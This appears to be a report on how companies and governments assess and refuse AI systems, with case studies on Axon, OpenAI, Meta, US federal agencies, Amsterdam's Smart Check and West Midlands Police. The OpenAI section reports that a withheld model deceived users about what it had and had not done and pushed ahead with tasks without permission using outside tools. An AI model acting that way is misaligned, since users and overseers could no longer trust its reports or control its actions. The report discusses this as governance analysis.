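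IBM's reasoning came closest to a proper test of benefit because the board compared the AI system with a plausible alternative, as NIST and the Council of Europe recommend. The board decided that people could check for fevers and masks manually with less intrusion on privacy, since no photographs would end up in a database. It found that the AI system added too little to justify the greater intrusion.

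Both refused projects with a known client were at an early stage. Turning down a client loses a company a sale, but cancelling its own product also wastes the work that went into it and embarrasses whoever championed it. Microsoft had already developed its voice software when the panel began its long debate, and the software had an attractive use in restoring speech to people who had lost it. The panel eventually restricted sales. Four cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they fit Kawakami and colleagues' argument that teams become more reluctant to consider alternatives the longer they work on something.

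The cases came from executives who run the ethics committees and had an incentive to choose ones that reflected well on them. A customer who tried to buy the voice software could confirm that Microsoft had restricted it, but outsiders cannot verify the unanimous vote that Google reported. The four decisions also do not show what share of proposals the committees refused.

### Axon and its ethics board

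Axon, the US company that makes Taser stun guns and police body cameras, had an ethics board of 12 outsiders, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials. In 2022, after studying the idea for more than a year, the board considered a small trial of drones armed with Tasers. Police would use them only where they might save an officer from firing a gun. The members voted 8 to 4 against the trial, according to the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). Because their role was only advisory, they also insisted on controls that Axon would need if it went ahead anyway.

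A few weeks later, on 2 June 2022, Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced a much bigger plan to place Taser drones in schools and other public places and use AI surveillance to activate them. The announcement came days after a mass shooting at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The board had never considered drones as a response to mass shootings, and its chair had begged Smith not to go public without consulting the members. Nine members resigned on 6 June. Axon said the same day that it was halting the project, according to Balsamo (2022) in *Company halts plans for Taser drone*.

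Axon went ahead despite the vote, but the public resignations stopped it, at least for a time. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) describes what the company did next. In April 2023 Axon wrote that it saw opportunities to explore robots with "less-lethal" weapons, and in July it bought Sky-Hero, a Belgian drone maker. By September it had no armed drone for sale but was still exploring the idea. Axon had also replaced the board with an advisory council led by one of its own executive vice-presidents. The council advises on a limited number of products a year, and The Markup found no public reports from it on Axon's website.

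The board had been more successful earlier. Its former members credit it with keeping facial recognition out of Axon's products and getting a tool for collecting data from social media withdrawn. They acknowledge that Axon had rejected some of their advice before 2022. The board could change products when Smith was willing to listen, but it had no power over a plan that he really wanted.

The benefit of the drones was never properly established. In reply to a critical shareholder, Axon estimated that police could probably have used a drone instead of lethal force in 57 per cent of fatal police shootings. When The Markup asked about the analysis behind the estimate, Axon didn't provide it. A review body with real authority could have refused to discuss a trial until it had seen the calculation.

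The Axon case also shows that what the public learns depends heavily on who sits on the board. The public knows the vote was 8 to 4 because the members were outsiders who planned to publish a report and were free to resign publicly. If eight employees had voted against the trial in an internal meeting, probably nobody outside the company would have heard about it.

### A finished model that OpenAI withheld

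OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026 but cancelled the release in late September. The Wall Street Journal article *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) described the decision as a rare case of a major AI developer dropping a release for safety reasons. OpenAI confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

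Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told Zeff that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and wasn't always honest with users about what it had and hadn't done. Jain said it was also more likely to push ahead with a task without permission, sometimes using outside tools and services when this might be unsafe.

OpenAI did not stop GPT-6.1 Astra for lack of benefit. The model was better than the company's earlier ones at writing and at completing difficult tasks without help. The case is therefore strong evidence that internal tests can lead a company to stop a valuable product, but it isn't evidence that OpenAI asks whether a product is worth building. OpenAI had already built this one, so the decision saved no development costs. The company said it would focus instead on the safety of future models, which it expected to be even more capable.

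OpenAI's reviewers had a clear baseline in the previous model. A test of whether a model is more deceptive than the last one is much easier to apply than a rule that benefits must substantially outweigh risks, and harder for a product manager to dispute. But a bad model would also pass this test if its predecessor was equally bad.

OpenAI's reasons for an earlier cancellation are more mixed. In March 2026, the company indefinitely postponed an erotic mode for ChatGPT, according to *OpenAI shelves ChatGPT adult mode, pivoting away from consumer gambles* (2026), an article in The Daily Perspective, a news site that has since closed. The article reported that age checks made too many errors, advisers feared for users' mental health, investors were concerned, and OpenAI's strategy had shifted. If this thinly sourced account is right, OpenAI may have shelved the mode because of the risk assessment,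 or it may have used the assessment as a respectable reason to drop something it no longer wanted.

### Refusals that never reach a committee

Companies should publish how many systems they refuse, but the number could mislead without further information, because a good adviser may stop a bad idea before it reaches review.

Microsoft set up an Emerging Technologies programme in 2025 to give teams early guidance on capabilities that its formal policies don't yet cover, such as agents that operate a computer. If an adviser persuades a team in its first week that an idea is hopeless, the idea never reaches the review panel to be refused.

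A manager can also cancel a project without a committee. Fortune (2021) reported that Spinelli, an executive at the software company LivePerson, had cancelled AI projects there and at previous employers over concerns about AI. The projects used customers' data to predict their behaviour, and Spinelli believes people should approve how companies use their data. These decisions became public only through an interview with a journalist.

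A committee's refusal rate leaves out projects that were dropped before the committee saw them. Suppose two companies each have 100 ideas for AI products. At the first, advisers talk 20 teams out of their ideas and the committee approves the other 80, so the company can report a refusal rate of zero. The second has no advisers and its committee refuses ten of the 100, so it can report a rate of 10 per cent, although it stopped half as many projects as the first. A third company with no advisers and a committee that approves everything would also report zero.

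To tell these companies apart, a reader would need to know how many ideas each registered, how many teams withdrew after getting advice, how many had to change their design, and how many were refused. These figures would show where in the process projects stop, although some of the 20 withdrawn ideas would probably have been dropped anyway for lack of money or data.

Companies have understandable reasons for keeping individual refusals private. A refusal can reveal a client's plans or a future product, and it can raise questions about why anyone proposed the project. These reasons don't apply to overall figures. Microsoft already publishes the percentage of its custom cases that come from financial services, and publishing the percentage it refused would reveal no more about any client. The cases in the Reuters article also show that a company can describe a refusal without naming the customer.

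### Meta's automated reviews

Meta now uses AI to do much of the work of reviewing its products and features for privacy, safety and security, whether or not those products and features use AI themselves. It carries out tens of thousands of these reviews a year, according to *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* (Protti, 2026), written by Meta's chief compliance and privacy officer for products.

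Until 2025, people did nearly all of Meta's risk assessments, and a change couldn't go out to billions of users until they approved it. In *Meta plans to replace humans with AI*, Allyn and Bond (2025) reported for the US broadcaster NPR on internal documents that described a plan to automate up to 90 per cent of these assessments. Under the new process, a product team completes a questionnaire and in most cases gets an "instant decision", which identifies risks and sets requirements. The team then verifies for itself that it has met them. People no longer review projects by default, but they do so if a project involves new risks or the team wants more feedback.

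Meta told NPR that it was automating only low-risk decisions and that it audits the results. The documents showed that it was also considering automation for AI safety, risks to young people, and violent or false content. Both can be true if most changes in these sensitive areas are minor, as they may well be. But deciding which changes are minor depends on answers from the team that wants to launch, and that team has the same reason to understate the risk as the city's project manager. Zvika Krieger, Meta's director of responsible innovation until 2022, told NPR that some earlier self-assessments had turned into "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks".

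In October 2025, Meta laid off more than 100 people from its risk team. According to The Week's *Meta layoffs* (2025), AI would review low-risk updates and people would audit them later, but people would still review anything high-risk or new.

There is a reasonable case for automating some of this. Protti writes that experts often spent hours collecting information and completing standard forms before a review could start. The new software fills in much of the paperwork and scans proposals and code during development, when problems are easier to fix. If Meta conducts 30,000 reviews a year and automates 90 per cent of them, its experts can review the remaining 3,000 carefully, which may well be better than having tired people skim all 30,000.

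Whether automated review is better in practice depends on what the software misses. Protti claims "dramatically better outcomes" but gives no error rate. To find one, Meta could have people review a random sample of projects without seeing the AI's decisions, then publish how often the two disagreed. Europe might provide another comparison. Documents NPR saw indicated that Meta's Irish headquarters would keep making decisions about products and data in the EU, so the same feature could go through two kinds of review.

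It is also unclear who at Meta can still refuse a product. A list of requirements tells a team how to go ahead, and a team that meets them all will expect to launch. The privacy group EPIC argues in *Does Meta Care About User Safety* that a risk assessment should sometimes lead a company to abandon its plan, and that this takes an understanding of the people affected as well as the code. Issues that the software flags or can't handle do go to people, according to *Meta's risk assessment updates look toward holistic approach*, an article from IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. But the research firm EMARKETER, citing the news site The Information, wrote that Meta's privacy teams might lose their authority over decisions to delay launches. If they did, a product team could launch even after a reviewer objected to a serious problem.

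## What government records show where assessment is compulsory

Companies can choose what to reveal about their reviews, but most US federal agencies must publish a yearly inventory of how they use AI. They also had until 3 April 2026 to apply safeguards, including an impact assessment, to any use with serious effects on people, or stop that use. The inventories list individual systems, so an outsider can look up a tool and compare its entry with last year's.

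### The US rule and its exceptions

The rule is in *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), memorandum M-25-21 from the White House's Office of Management and Budget. A use of AI is "high-impact" if its output serves as "a principal basis" for decisions or actions that significantly affect, for example, people's civil rights, safety, or access to housing, credit or government services. The label can apply even when a person oversees the decision.

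The memorandum lists 15 categories of use that are presumed to be high-impact, including medical diagnosis, crime forecasting and the detection of fraud against government services. An official can overturn the presumption by explaining in writing to the agency's chief AI officer why a particular use doesn't meet the definition.

If a federal agency ran the city's housing benefit model, its staff could disagree in good faith about the label. A caseworker decides whether to pay, so the score isn't obviously a principal basis for that decision. But the score determines which claims get an extra check, and a check that delays the rent by three weeks has a significant effect on a family.

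A high-impact use needs seven safeguards: testing before deployment, an impact assessment, monitoring, staff training, human oversight, a way to appeal, and a way for users and the public to give feedback. The impact assessment must state the system's purpose and its expected benefit "as compared to existing agency processes", supported by metrics or a qualitative analysis. It also covers data quality, effects on privacy and civil rights, costs, and reassessment dates. Someone in the agency who didn't help develop the system reviews the assessment, and an official signs to accept the risk.

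The required baseline is clear but undemanding, because it lets an agency ignore alternatives such as a better application form.

Most of the safeguards come from the Biden administration's version of the rule, the Office of Management and Budget's *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), which had its own deadline of 1 December 2024. The 2024 memorandum also directed agencies not to use AI if its benefits did not "meaningfully outweigh" its risks, or if tests had not shown that it would achieve its expected benefits. The Trump administration's version dropped both rules. Agencies must still stop a high-impact use if they can't mitigate its risks properly, but they no longer have to stop one because its benefits are weak.

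The current rule has two formal exceptions. A chief AI officer can waive a safeguard that would increase the overall risk or seriously obstruct critical operations. Pilots are exempt if they are limited in scale and duration and the chief AI officer has certified them.

### What agencies did about the deadline

In April 2026 FedScoop, a news site that covers federal technology, asked 28 agencies how they had responded. *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* combines their answers with information from their inventories. Some agencies complied, some stopped using systems, and some decided that a system wasn't high-impact after all.

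| Agency | Main response | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | Complied | Filled in nine fields on safeguards for each of 90 deployed uses; retired four others or moved them back to pre-deployment |
| NASA | Complied in part | Said its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed no completed independent review |
| State | Complied in part, stopped one use | Retired one of three high-impact uses; gave no information on appeals for the other two |
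| Labor | Stopped some uses | Said it had paused or discontinued any use that fell short; its inventory lists one high-impact use |
| Energy | Reclassified | Removed the label from two deployed uses at a national laboratory |
| Environmental Protection Agency | Reclassified | Removed the label from a records management system; its one deployed high-impact use still lacked some safeguards |

The departments of Justice, Homeland Security, Commerce, Transportation, and Health and Human Services had neither answered FedScoop nor posted an update. This is a serious gap because Justice and Homeland Security have more high-impact uses than any agency except Veterans Affairs, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. The FBI, part of the Justice Department, reported nine high-impact uses for 2025, including facial recognition, and had not completed the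 required assessments, according to FEDagent's *DOJ Expands AI Use for Law Enforcement*.

Veterans Affairs had the most to do, and it seems to have completed every field for its 90 uses, which include tools that help review the results of colonoscopies and breast exams. This was unusual, as Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) found that more than 85 per cent of deployed high-impact uses in the 2025 inventories lacked some of the required information. The timing suggests that the deadline prompted Veterans Affairs to fill in the fields. It is harder to tell whether the deadline also prompted the safeguards, since a hospital might have tested its colonoscopy software long before reporting was required.

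NASA's own inventory listed the independent review as unfinished and the monitoring plans as still in progress. If NASA hadn't published those fields, the public would have had no record to check its spokesperson's assurance against.

There is less evidence about the AI systems that agencies stopped using. The Department of Labor didn't say how many systems it had paused or which ones, and its previous inventory had no risk levels, so outsiders can't work this out. Some of the four uses that Veterans Affairs withdrew may return once the paperwork is ready.

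Homeland Security posted its update in July, three months late. FedScoop's *Homeland Security's updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* reports that the department had retired three high-impact uses. One was the "Hurricane Score", which the immigration enforcement agency ICE had used since 2019 to rate people from one to five on how likely they were to abscond while their cases were pending. Another was a tool for screening job applicants' CVs, which the department retired within about six months of introducing it.

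The rule that makes agencies stop non-compliant uses may explain these results, but the department didn't answer FedScoop's questions. Valerie Wirtschafter, a Brookings researcher, guessed that the Hurricane Score hadn't helped ICE as intended. If so, ICE might have dropped it even without a deadline.

ICE changed a licence plate reader's status back to "pilot" and deleted the entries on its safeguards, which had all read "in-progress". The Department of Homeland Security had listed the tool as operational since September 2025. Unless ICE also used the tool less, the change removed the record of safeguards without reducing the risk.

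### When a lower label is a correction

Agencies can comply most easily by giving an AI use a lower label, which removes all seven safeguards. A waiver removes only the safeguards it names, and it requires a written risk assessment, a report to the budget office within 30 days and renewal every year. Under the 2024 memorandum, only the chief AI officer could overturn the presumption that a use needed safeguards, after a documented risk assessment. Now another official can overturn it and notify the chief AI officer.

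This may explain why waivers are rare. FedScoop's *Here’s how federal agencies say they’re tackling AI use under Trump* covered about 20 agencies' compliance plans in autumn 2025. Nearly all described a process for granting waivers, but none disclosed an approved one. In April 2026 FedScoop found one in use, for a document search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although the tool wasn't classed as high-impact.

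Some downgrades probably correct labels that were too high. The two at the Energy Department were Copilot for Microsoft 365, a general office assistant, and Copilot Studio, a tool for building assistants. If laboratory staff use them to draft emails and summarise documents, nobody's rights are at stake, and full safeguards would take reviewers' time away from riskier tools. But staff could also use an office assistant to rank job applicants, so the right label depends on which uses the laboratory allows.

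Brookings matched more than 1,000 AI uses across the 2024 and 2025 inventories. Of the 207 that agencies had flagged as affecting rights or safety in 2024, 175 kept an equivalent label and 32 lost it, including nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department. Eight other uses gained the label. Agencies did not relabel uses wholesale, but they removed the label four times as often as they added it. That could be because they preferred less work or because they had been too cautious in the first year.

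Agencies justified more than half of the downgrades by saying that the AI wasn't the principal basis for a decision. The 2025 inventories also list 110 uses that agencies presumed to be high-impact but then determined were not, many of them for the same reason. Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether AI is a principal basis for a decision, and much easier to tell whether it is part of the process at all. But a test based on whether AI is part of the process would also cover many trivial uses, such as spell-checking a decision letter.

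Departments differ widely in the share of their AI uses they label high-impact. According to FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS’s AI uses are ‘high impact.’*, Health and Human Services labelled two of its nearly 450 uses this way, while Veterans Affairs labelled 59 per cent of its own. Veterans Affairs runs hospitals, which explains some of the difference, but Health and Human Services also handles health insurance and the care of unaccompanied migrant children.

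In August 2026 the government's personnel office advised that AI for evaluating job applicants generally isn't high-impact, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use* (2026), although the budget office's list of uses presumed to be high-impact includes pre-employment screening. The personnel office argued that "overly cautious" agencies were missing out on better and faster hiring. In its view, AI is generally not a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the supporting data, evaluates the reasoning and then adopts the result.

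That standard is reasonable for an official who does all this, but a recruiter with 600 applications and an AI summary of each may not. Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, welcomed the clearer instructions but objected that a tool can summarise candidates and recommend some of them, and so strongly influence who gets the job, without any of the safeguards. Before lowering the tool's label, an agency could record how often recruiters open the original applications, which would help show how much they rely on the tool.

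An agency that lowers a system's risk label should at least publish its reason. Homeland Security did so for a visa database with facial recognition, explaining that officers use it as an advanced search function. Its border agency gave no reason for downgrading a mobile identity tool for travellers, and deleted the information it had published on safeguards. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology said that when the department decides a system is lower risk, "the file gets thinner". The department raised the label on one tool, an airport security system called Answer Engine, and published information on its safeguards.

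Inspectors general can check an agency's label against the system itself, which outsiders rarely get to do. As of the April deadline, the Small Business Administration had reported no high-impact uses. In September its inspector general described a pilot of a model to detect fraud in pandemic loans, which was missing from the inventory. FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026) reports that managers said the model wasn't high-impact even though it might flag loans as fraudulent. The inspector general disagreed, and the budget office's list covers both loans and fraud detection.

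The agency accepted all six of the inspector general's recommendations, including one to develop a better process for identifying high-impact uses. That doesn't commit the agency to changing this model's label. Even if the model were labelled high-impact, a properly certified pilot would be exempt from the safeguards.

### Records in Canada and the Netherlands

US agencies have to document their impact assessments but don't have to publish them. The Labor Department, for example, keeps its forms in a "secure repository". The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat requires Canadian departments to publish their results.

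Canada's public record was slow to develop. *New algorithmic assessment tool promotes responsible use of AI in government* (Research Money) cited a newspaper report that, in the early days of the rule, departments had submitted only one assessment, from the Treasury Board itself. *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* (Kaye, 2024) names several bodies that had used the process by August 2024, including the employment and transport agencies and the federal police.

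The record also has gaps by design, because the rule covers only systems that departments developed or bought after 1 April 2020. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* calls for a new assessment when one of these systems changes significantly. An older system could therefore be missing from the record even if it affects many more people than a newer one. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making*, a consultation document, lists the rule's scope, periodic review and the timing of publication among the challenges.

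Counting the published assessments wouldn't show how well departments comply without a count of the systems that need one. Thirty assessments would cover nearly all the eligible systems in a government with 32, but only a tenth in a government with 300. A breakdown by impact level would also be ambiguous. If most systems were at Level I, departments might be automating only minor decisions, or they might be underrating their systems' impact.

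Dutch auditors instead began by finding out what AI the government had. For the Netherlands Court of Audit's *Focus on AI in central government* (2024), 70 public bodies reported 433 systems that they were using, were testing or had given up. Only 5 per cent of these were in the government's public register of algorithms, though not all had to be. The register has since grown to 1,000 algorithms, many of which may not be AI, according to a letter to parliament from the Dutch Ministry of the Interior (2025).

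The Court's full report, *Focus op AI bij de rijksoverheid* (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024), shows that the organisations had assessed the risks of 46 per cent of the systems but not of 28 per cent. For the remaining 26 per cent, it was unknown whether anyone had assessed the risks. The organisations rated 30 systems as high-risk, and a third of those had no risk assessment.

The Dutch government had no standard assessment tool at the time, so an "assessment" could be anything from a privacy check to a method the organisation had invented. The 433 systems also include experiments and abandoned projects, and only 120 were in use. This makes the overall figure less alarming than it looks, but the missing assessments for high-risk systems are harder to excuse.

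The Court didn't check any of these answers, and it warned that organisations have an incentive to avoid the high-risk label because it brings stricter duties under the EU's AI Act. In a presentation of the findings, the Court quoted an organisation that had put advanced image and text processing in the "limited" risk class and expected to reclassify some of its systems "when we get round to the actual classification" (Algemene Rekenkamer, 2024). The US downgrades attracted attention because the systems had once had a higher label, but a system labelled too low from the start has no earlier label to compare.

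### Changes to systems and effects on people

The inventories are much better evidence that an agency has filled in a form than that it has changed a system. For example, one use that Health and Human Services no longer labels high-impact is a tool for processing reports about the safety of migrant children released from government care. According to the 2024 inventory, the tool would recommend which reports staff should handle first. The 2025 inventory lists what appears to be the same tool under a new title and mentions only extracting information and checking that forms are complete.

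If the department removed the ranking, it made the kind of design change an assessment should produce, and the lower label may be right. If it only rewrote the description, staff may still be reading the reports in the order the AI suggests, and an urgent report could be near the bottom. The department didn't respond to FedScoop's questions about its inventory.

Short entries make such changes hard to interpret. According to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government Is Ballooning*, a description is typically one sentence long. Some agencies don't give their systems permanent identifiers, so a renamed tool can look like one retired tool and one new one. A dated list of changes for each system, with the reason for each, would solve much of this.

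Retirements are also hard to interpret, because they don't necessarily mean that agencies are weeding out bad systems. About 9 per cent of the uses in the US inventories for 2025 had been retired. When the Dutch auditors asked about 141 systems that public bodies had given up, the organisations said that 82 had worked as well as expected or better. Some had ended because nobody had the capacity to develop them further.

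Effects on people are the hardest to find. The US memorandum comes close to requiring useful evidence, because agencies have to state the benefit they expect and compare it with their existing process. If agencies published that forecast and, a year later, the result, readers could see whether a system had delivered the expected benefit. The Dutch figures suggest that many agencies would struggle to do this. For 35 per cent of the systems in use, the organisation using the system didn't know whether it was meeting expectations, in some cases because the organisation had never set goals.

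For *Audit of 9 government algorithms finds 6 do not meet basic requirements* (2022), published two years before the survey, the Netherlands Court of Audit examined the systems themselves, so its finding is more reliable than 433 self-descriptions. But a system that fails an audit may still do some good. The Dutch Social Insurance Bank had stopped using an algorithm that assessed applications for personal budgets, and the Court found that doing so can leave officials with more manual work and fewer warnings of possible misuse.

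## Two public bodies followed from proposal to decision

A government inventory can show that an agency retired an AI system, but seldom why. A case study can help explain why, because it follows a system from proposal to decision and puts the events in order. For example, a committee's objection in March may have caused a design change in May, but it couldn't have caused one made in February. Minutes and interviews can then help explain how one event led to the next. But a case study can't show how often the same thing happens elsewhere, and organisations that open their files to researchers are probably more careful than most.

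Amsterdam and West Midlands Police, the force that covers Birmingham and the surrounding area, have both left unusually full records.

### What Amsterdam wanted from Smart Check

When someone applies for welfare in Amsterdam, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. An investigator can then demand bank statements, summon the applicant or visit their home unannounced, which may delay the payment. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), based on a joint investigation by MIT Technology Review, the non-profit Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper Trouw.

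The city designed a model called Smart Check to take over this first screening, much like the imaginary city's housing benefit model. The city hoped to investigate fewer people and find errors in a larger share of those it did investigate. It forecast savings of €2.4 million a year and expected to spare up to 125 people from debt collection. Trouw's *Amsterdam Wanted To Use AI To Make Social Assistance Fairer* (2025) describes keeping people out of debt as the main aim, since applicants who receive too much have to repay the excess.

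Amsterdam officials began the design in 2019. They had good reason to be careful, because the Dutch authorities had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud in a scandal over an algorithm in the national child care benefits system. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam's team chose a type of model whose scoring people can follow. The final version used 15 characteristics, such as an applicant's assets and number of registered addresses, and left out gender, nationality, age and postcode.

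The paperwork for Smart Check was thorough. The system's entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, *Researchworthiness*, lists a data protection assessment, a general AI impact assessment and IAMA, the Dutch fundamental rights assessment. It also describes three human checks. One employee would confirm that a flagged application deserved investigation, a second would investigate, and a third would decide on the benefit. The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consultancy Deloitte all approved the project.

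### An objection from welfare recipients

The Participation Council, an advisory body of up to 15 benefit recipients and representatives of interest groups, did not approve. The team first presented Smart Check to the council in autumn 2021, about two years after design began. In March 2022, after two more meetings, the council advised the city to stop.

According to the city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the council gave three reasons. It considered the use of variables such as year of birth discriminatory, because this treated age as a sign of fraud. It thought the city was using algorithms on citizens' data without enough transparency or democratic control. It also considered it disproportionate to process everyone's personal data to find a small number of irregularities. In its letter, the council put the share of fraudulent applications at only about 3 per cent.

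The city responded to one objection by removing age and some other variables from the model, then carried on. It did not act on the other objection, which it could have met only by abandoning the model. Proportionality is also the central test in the IAMA, so the council and the officials were answering much the same question, and the city went by the officials' answer alone.

### The bias that changed direction

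The team tested the first working model on recent applications in May 2022, two months after the council's letter. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, without consequences for the applicants. The model was about 30 per cent more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

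Whether a model is biased can depend on how you measure bias. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives four measures of bias for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Share of all applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Share of flagged applicants wrongly flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |
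| Share of applicants needing no investigation who were flagged anyway | 25.9% | 43.9% |

The model disadvantaged Dutch applicants on the third measure, because a flag against a Dutch person was more likely to be a mistake, and disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the other three. The measures conflict because the two groups differed in the underlying data. The percentages imply that about 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones were labelled "worth investigating". When groups differ like this, closing one gap tends to widen another. The difference could itself reflect old prejudice, since the model learned from 3,400 past investigations and the city had chosen whom to investigate.

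The city chose the second measure because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. It then reweighted the training data so that investigation-worthy cases counted for less if the applicant had a non-Western nationality and for more if they had a Western one. The gap between these groups almost disappeared, but the model's existing tendency to wrongly flag full-time parents got worse.

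The team also measured the bias of its caseworkers, which few organisations do. The caseworkers made the opposite mistakes, wrongly flagging Dutch people and women more often. In internal tests, the corrected model was 20 per cent more accurate than the caseworkers.

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who was advising the city, warned that equal treatment of migrants overall might hide unequal treatment of migrant women, or of migrant women in certain neighbourhoods. He thought no amount of correction would make the system acceptable.

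### The live pilot and the decision to stop

In the spring and summer of 2023, Smart Check scored nearly 1,600 real applications. To succeed, it had to treat groups equally and identify the right cases better than caseworkers did. According to Lighthouse Reports, it failed on both counts. It caused more investigations instead of fewer, and the chance that an investigation was justified barely changed. It was 22 per cent more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others, the reverse of the first model's bias.

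The excess of investigations was fairly simple to explain, though the new bias was harder. More than half of the cases in the training data deserved investigation, but the caseworkers had been flagging only about 7 per cent of people. A model trained on such data will probably flag too many ordinary applicants, and the team could have corrected this by requiring a higher score before flagging someone.

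The city gave a more favourable account of the model, reporting that Smart Check appeared to outperform the old method and produced fewer false alarms, but that the analysis of bias was inconclusive. The two accounts of the bias may differ less than they seem to. Suppose the model wrongly flagged 80 of 800 men and 98 of 800 women. Women would be wrongly flagged about 22 per cent more often, but a gap at least this large would arise by chance about one time in seven even if the model treated both sexes alike.

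The disagreement over performance is harder to settle. Lighthouse Reports writes that the model fully replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, whereas the Pulitzer Center article describes a person reviewing the same applications. If Lighthouse Reports is right, the city had no parallel decisions and could compare the model only with caseworkers' earlier results. A few hundred random checks, like those the imaginary city kept, would have given it a better baseline.

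In late November 2023, Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman responsible for social affairs, stopped the project. Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, had wanted about 12 more months to improve the model. Groot Wassink later told the city council that a pilot showing enormous bias would have been very difficult to justify, and that other parties would have been right to criticise him. The council backed the decision in April 2024. The project had cost €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte, by the city's rough estimate.

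The responsible AI process changed the model. The team removed variables after consultation and reweighted the data after the early bias test. But none of the written assessments stopped the project. The evidence against it came from the live pilot, and the process deserves some credit for that evidence because the city had decided in advance what the pilot had to show. The decision about how to respond was political. The same findings could have supported another year of work, but earlier that month de Zwart had advised the city and its council to stop, and Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes officials ending the project as political pressure grew.

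### Did the process work in Amsterdam?

One can read this as a success, because the city tried an idea on a limited number of people, found that it couldn't show the model was fair, and stopped before using it on everyone. Rotterdam, by contrast, told Lighthouse Reports that it had never tested whether its own welfare model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately. Amsterdam also gave the journalists its code and ran their tests on data that it couldn't legally share, so outsiders could check much of its account.

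Critics see a failure, because the people Smart Check would score had told the city to stop 20 months earlier. De Zwart said the city had used every responsible AI tool and still continued with "something that is fundamentally a bad idea". Elisabeth IJmker, a Green member of the city council, learned of the project only in the month the pilot was due to start. A colleague suggested to her that the city could have spent the money on staff to contact people in person. De Zwart would have preferred an algorithm that finds people who are entitled to welfare but haven't applied.

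The critics have the better case on whether the city should have built the model. The assessments helped find and reduce bias, but they gave the council's main objection no influence over the outcome. If the pilot had gone well, the city would presumably have kept the model, even though that success would have had no bearing on the council's view that scoring every applicant was disproportionate.

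It is less clear whether stopping left applicants better off. The alderman had required the city to rule out unintended discrimination with certainty, a standard its caseworkers couldn't meet either. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, called the outcome "a bit like no decision", because the city went back to a process with its own biases. Gemeente Amsterdam's *Afdoening motie 780 van het lid Veldhuyzen van de Lijst Ahmadi-Veldhuyzen*, a 2024 draft letter to the city council, describes a plan to add random checks to the usual ones to see whether bias affects enforcement. Such checks would have been a good first step in 2019. As of mid-2025, the city had repeatedly postponed a promised report on human bias in the welfare process.

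The public register doesn't help anyone learn from the case. Its entry, last changed in September 2025, lists Smart Check as out of use but still gives the advantages the city expected before the pilot, including that the model would choose cases better than staff.

### The West Midlands committee

West Midlands Police has a Data Analytics Lab that builds tools such as forecasts of reoffending. Since 2019 an ethics committee has advised on the lab's projects. West Midlands Police Ethics Committee's *Terms of Reference* (2019) set out what it can recommend:

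- approve the project
- approve it with minor amendments
- approve it with major amendments
- reject it
- ask the lab for more information before giving advice
- continue or change course, once a project is in use

The committee advises the chief constable, who runs the force, and the police and crime commissioner, the elected official who oversees it. They must consider the advice but don't have to follow it. If they don't, they must tell the committee and normally give reasons. The chief constable can also withhold a project from the committee in very exceptional circumstances, such as a matter of national security.

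The best account of what followed is *Ethical review to support Responsible Artificial Intelligence (AI) in policing* (Oswald, Paterson-Young and colleagues, 2024). It draws on the minutes, observation of two of the lab's tools, and interviews with ten committee members, six people from the police and the lab, and ten community representatives. Marion Oswald has chaired the committee since it began, and her earlier paper on it, *A three-pillar approach to achieving trustworthy and accountable use of AI* (2022), describes her role as akin to that of an "observing participant". Her position gives the research good access, but it is also a reason to treat the praise with some caution and give more weight to the faults it reports.

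The public record doesn't give a reliable count of refusals. One committee member told the researchers that "numerous projects" had not continued, but gave no number. Oswald and colleagues found no public document that systematically shows whether the force followed the advice on each project.

The clearest example of a stopped project is Most Serious Violence, a national police analytics programme's model for predicting who would commit a gun or knife offence within two years. A police interviewee called what the developers offered a "fifty four percent prediction". If this means that 54 of every 100 people flagged would offend, police might have visited the homes of 46 who would not. The committee repeatedly objected that the prediction wasn't good enough. It then emerged that the code contained an error and the true figure was much lower.

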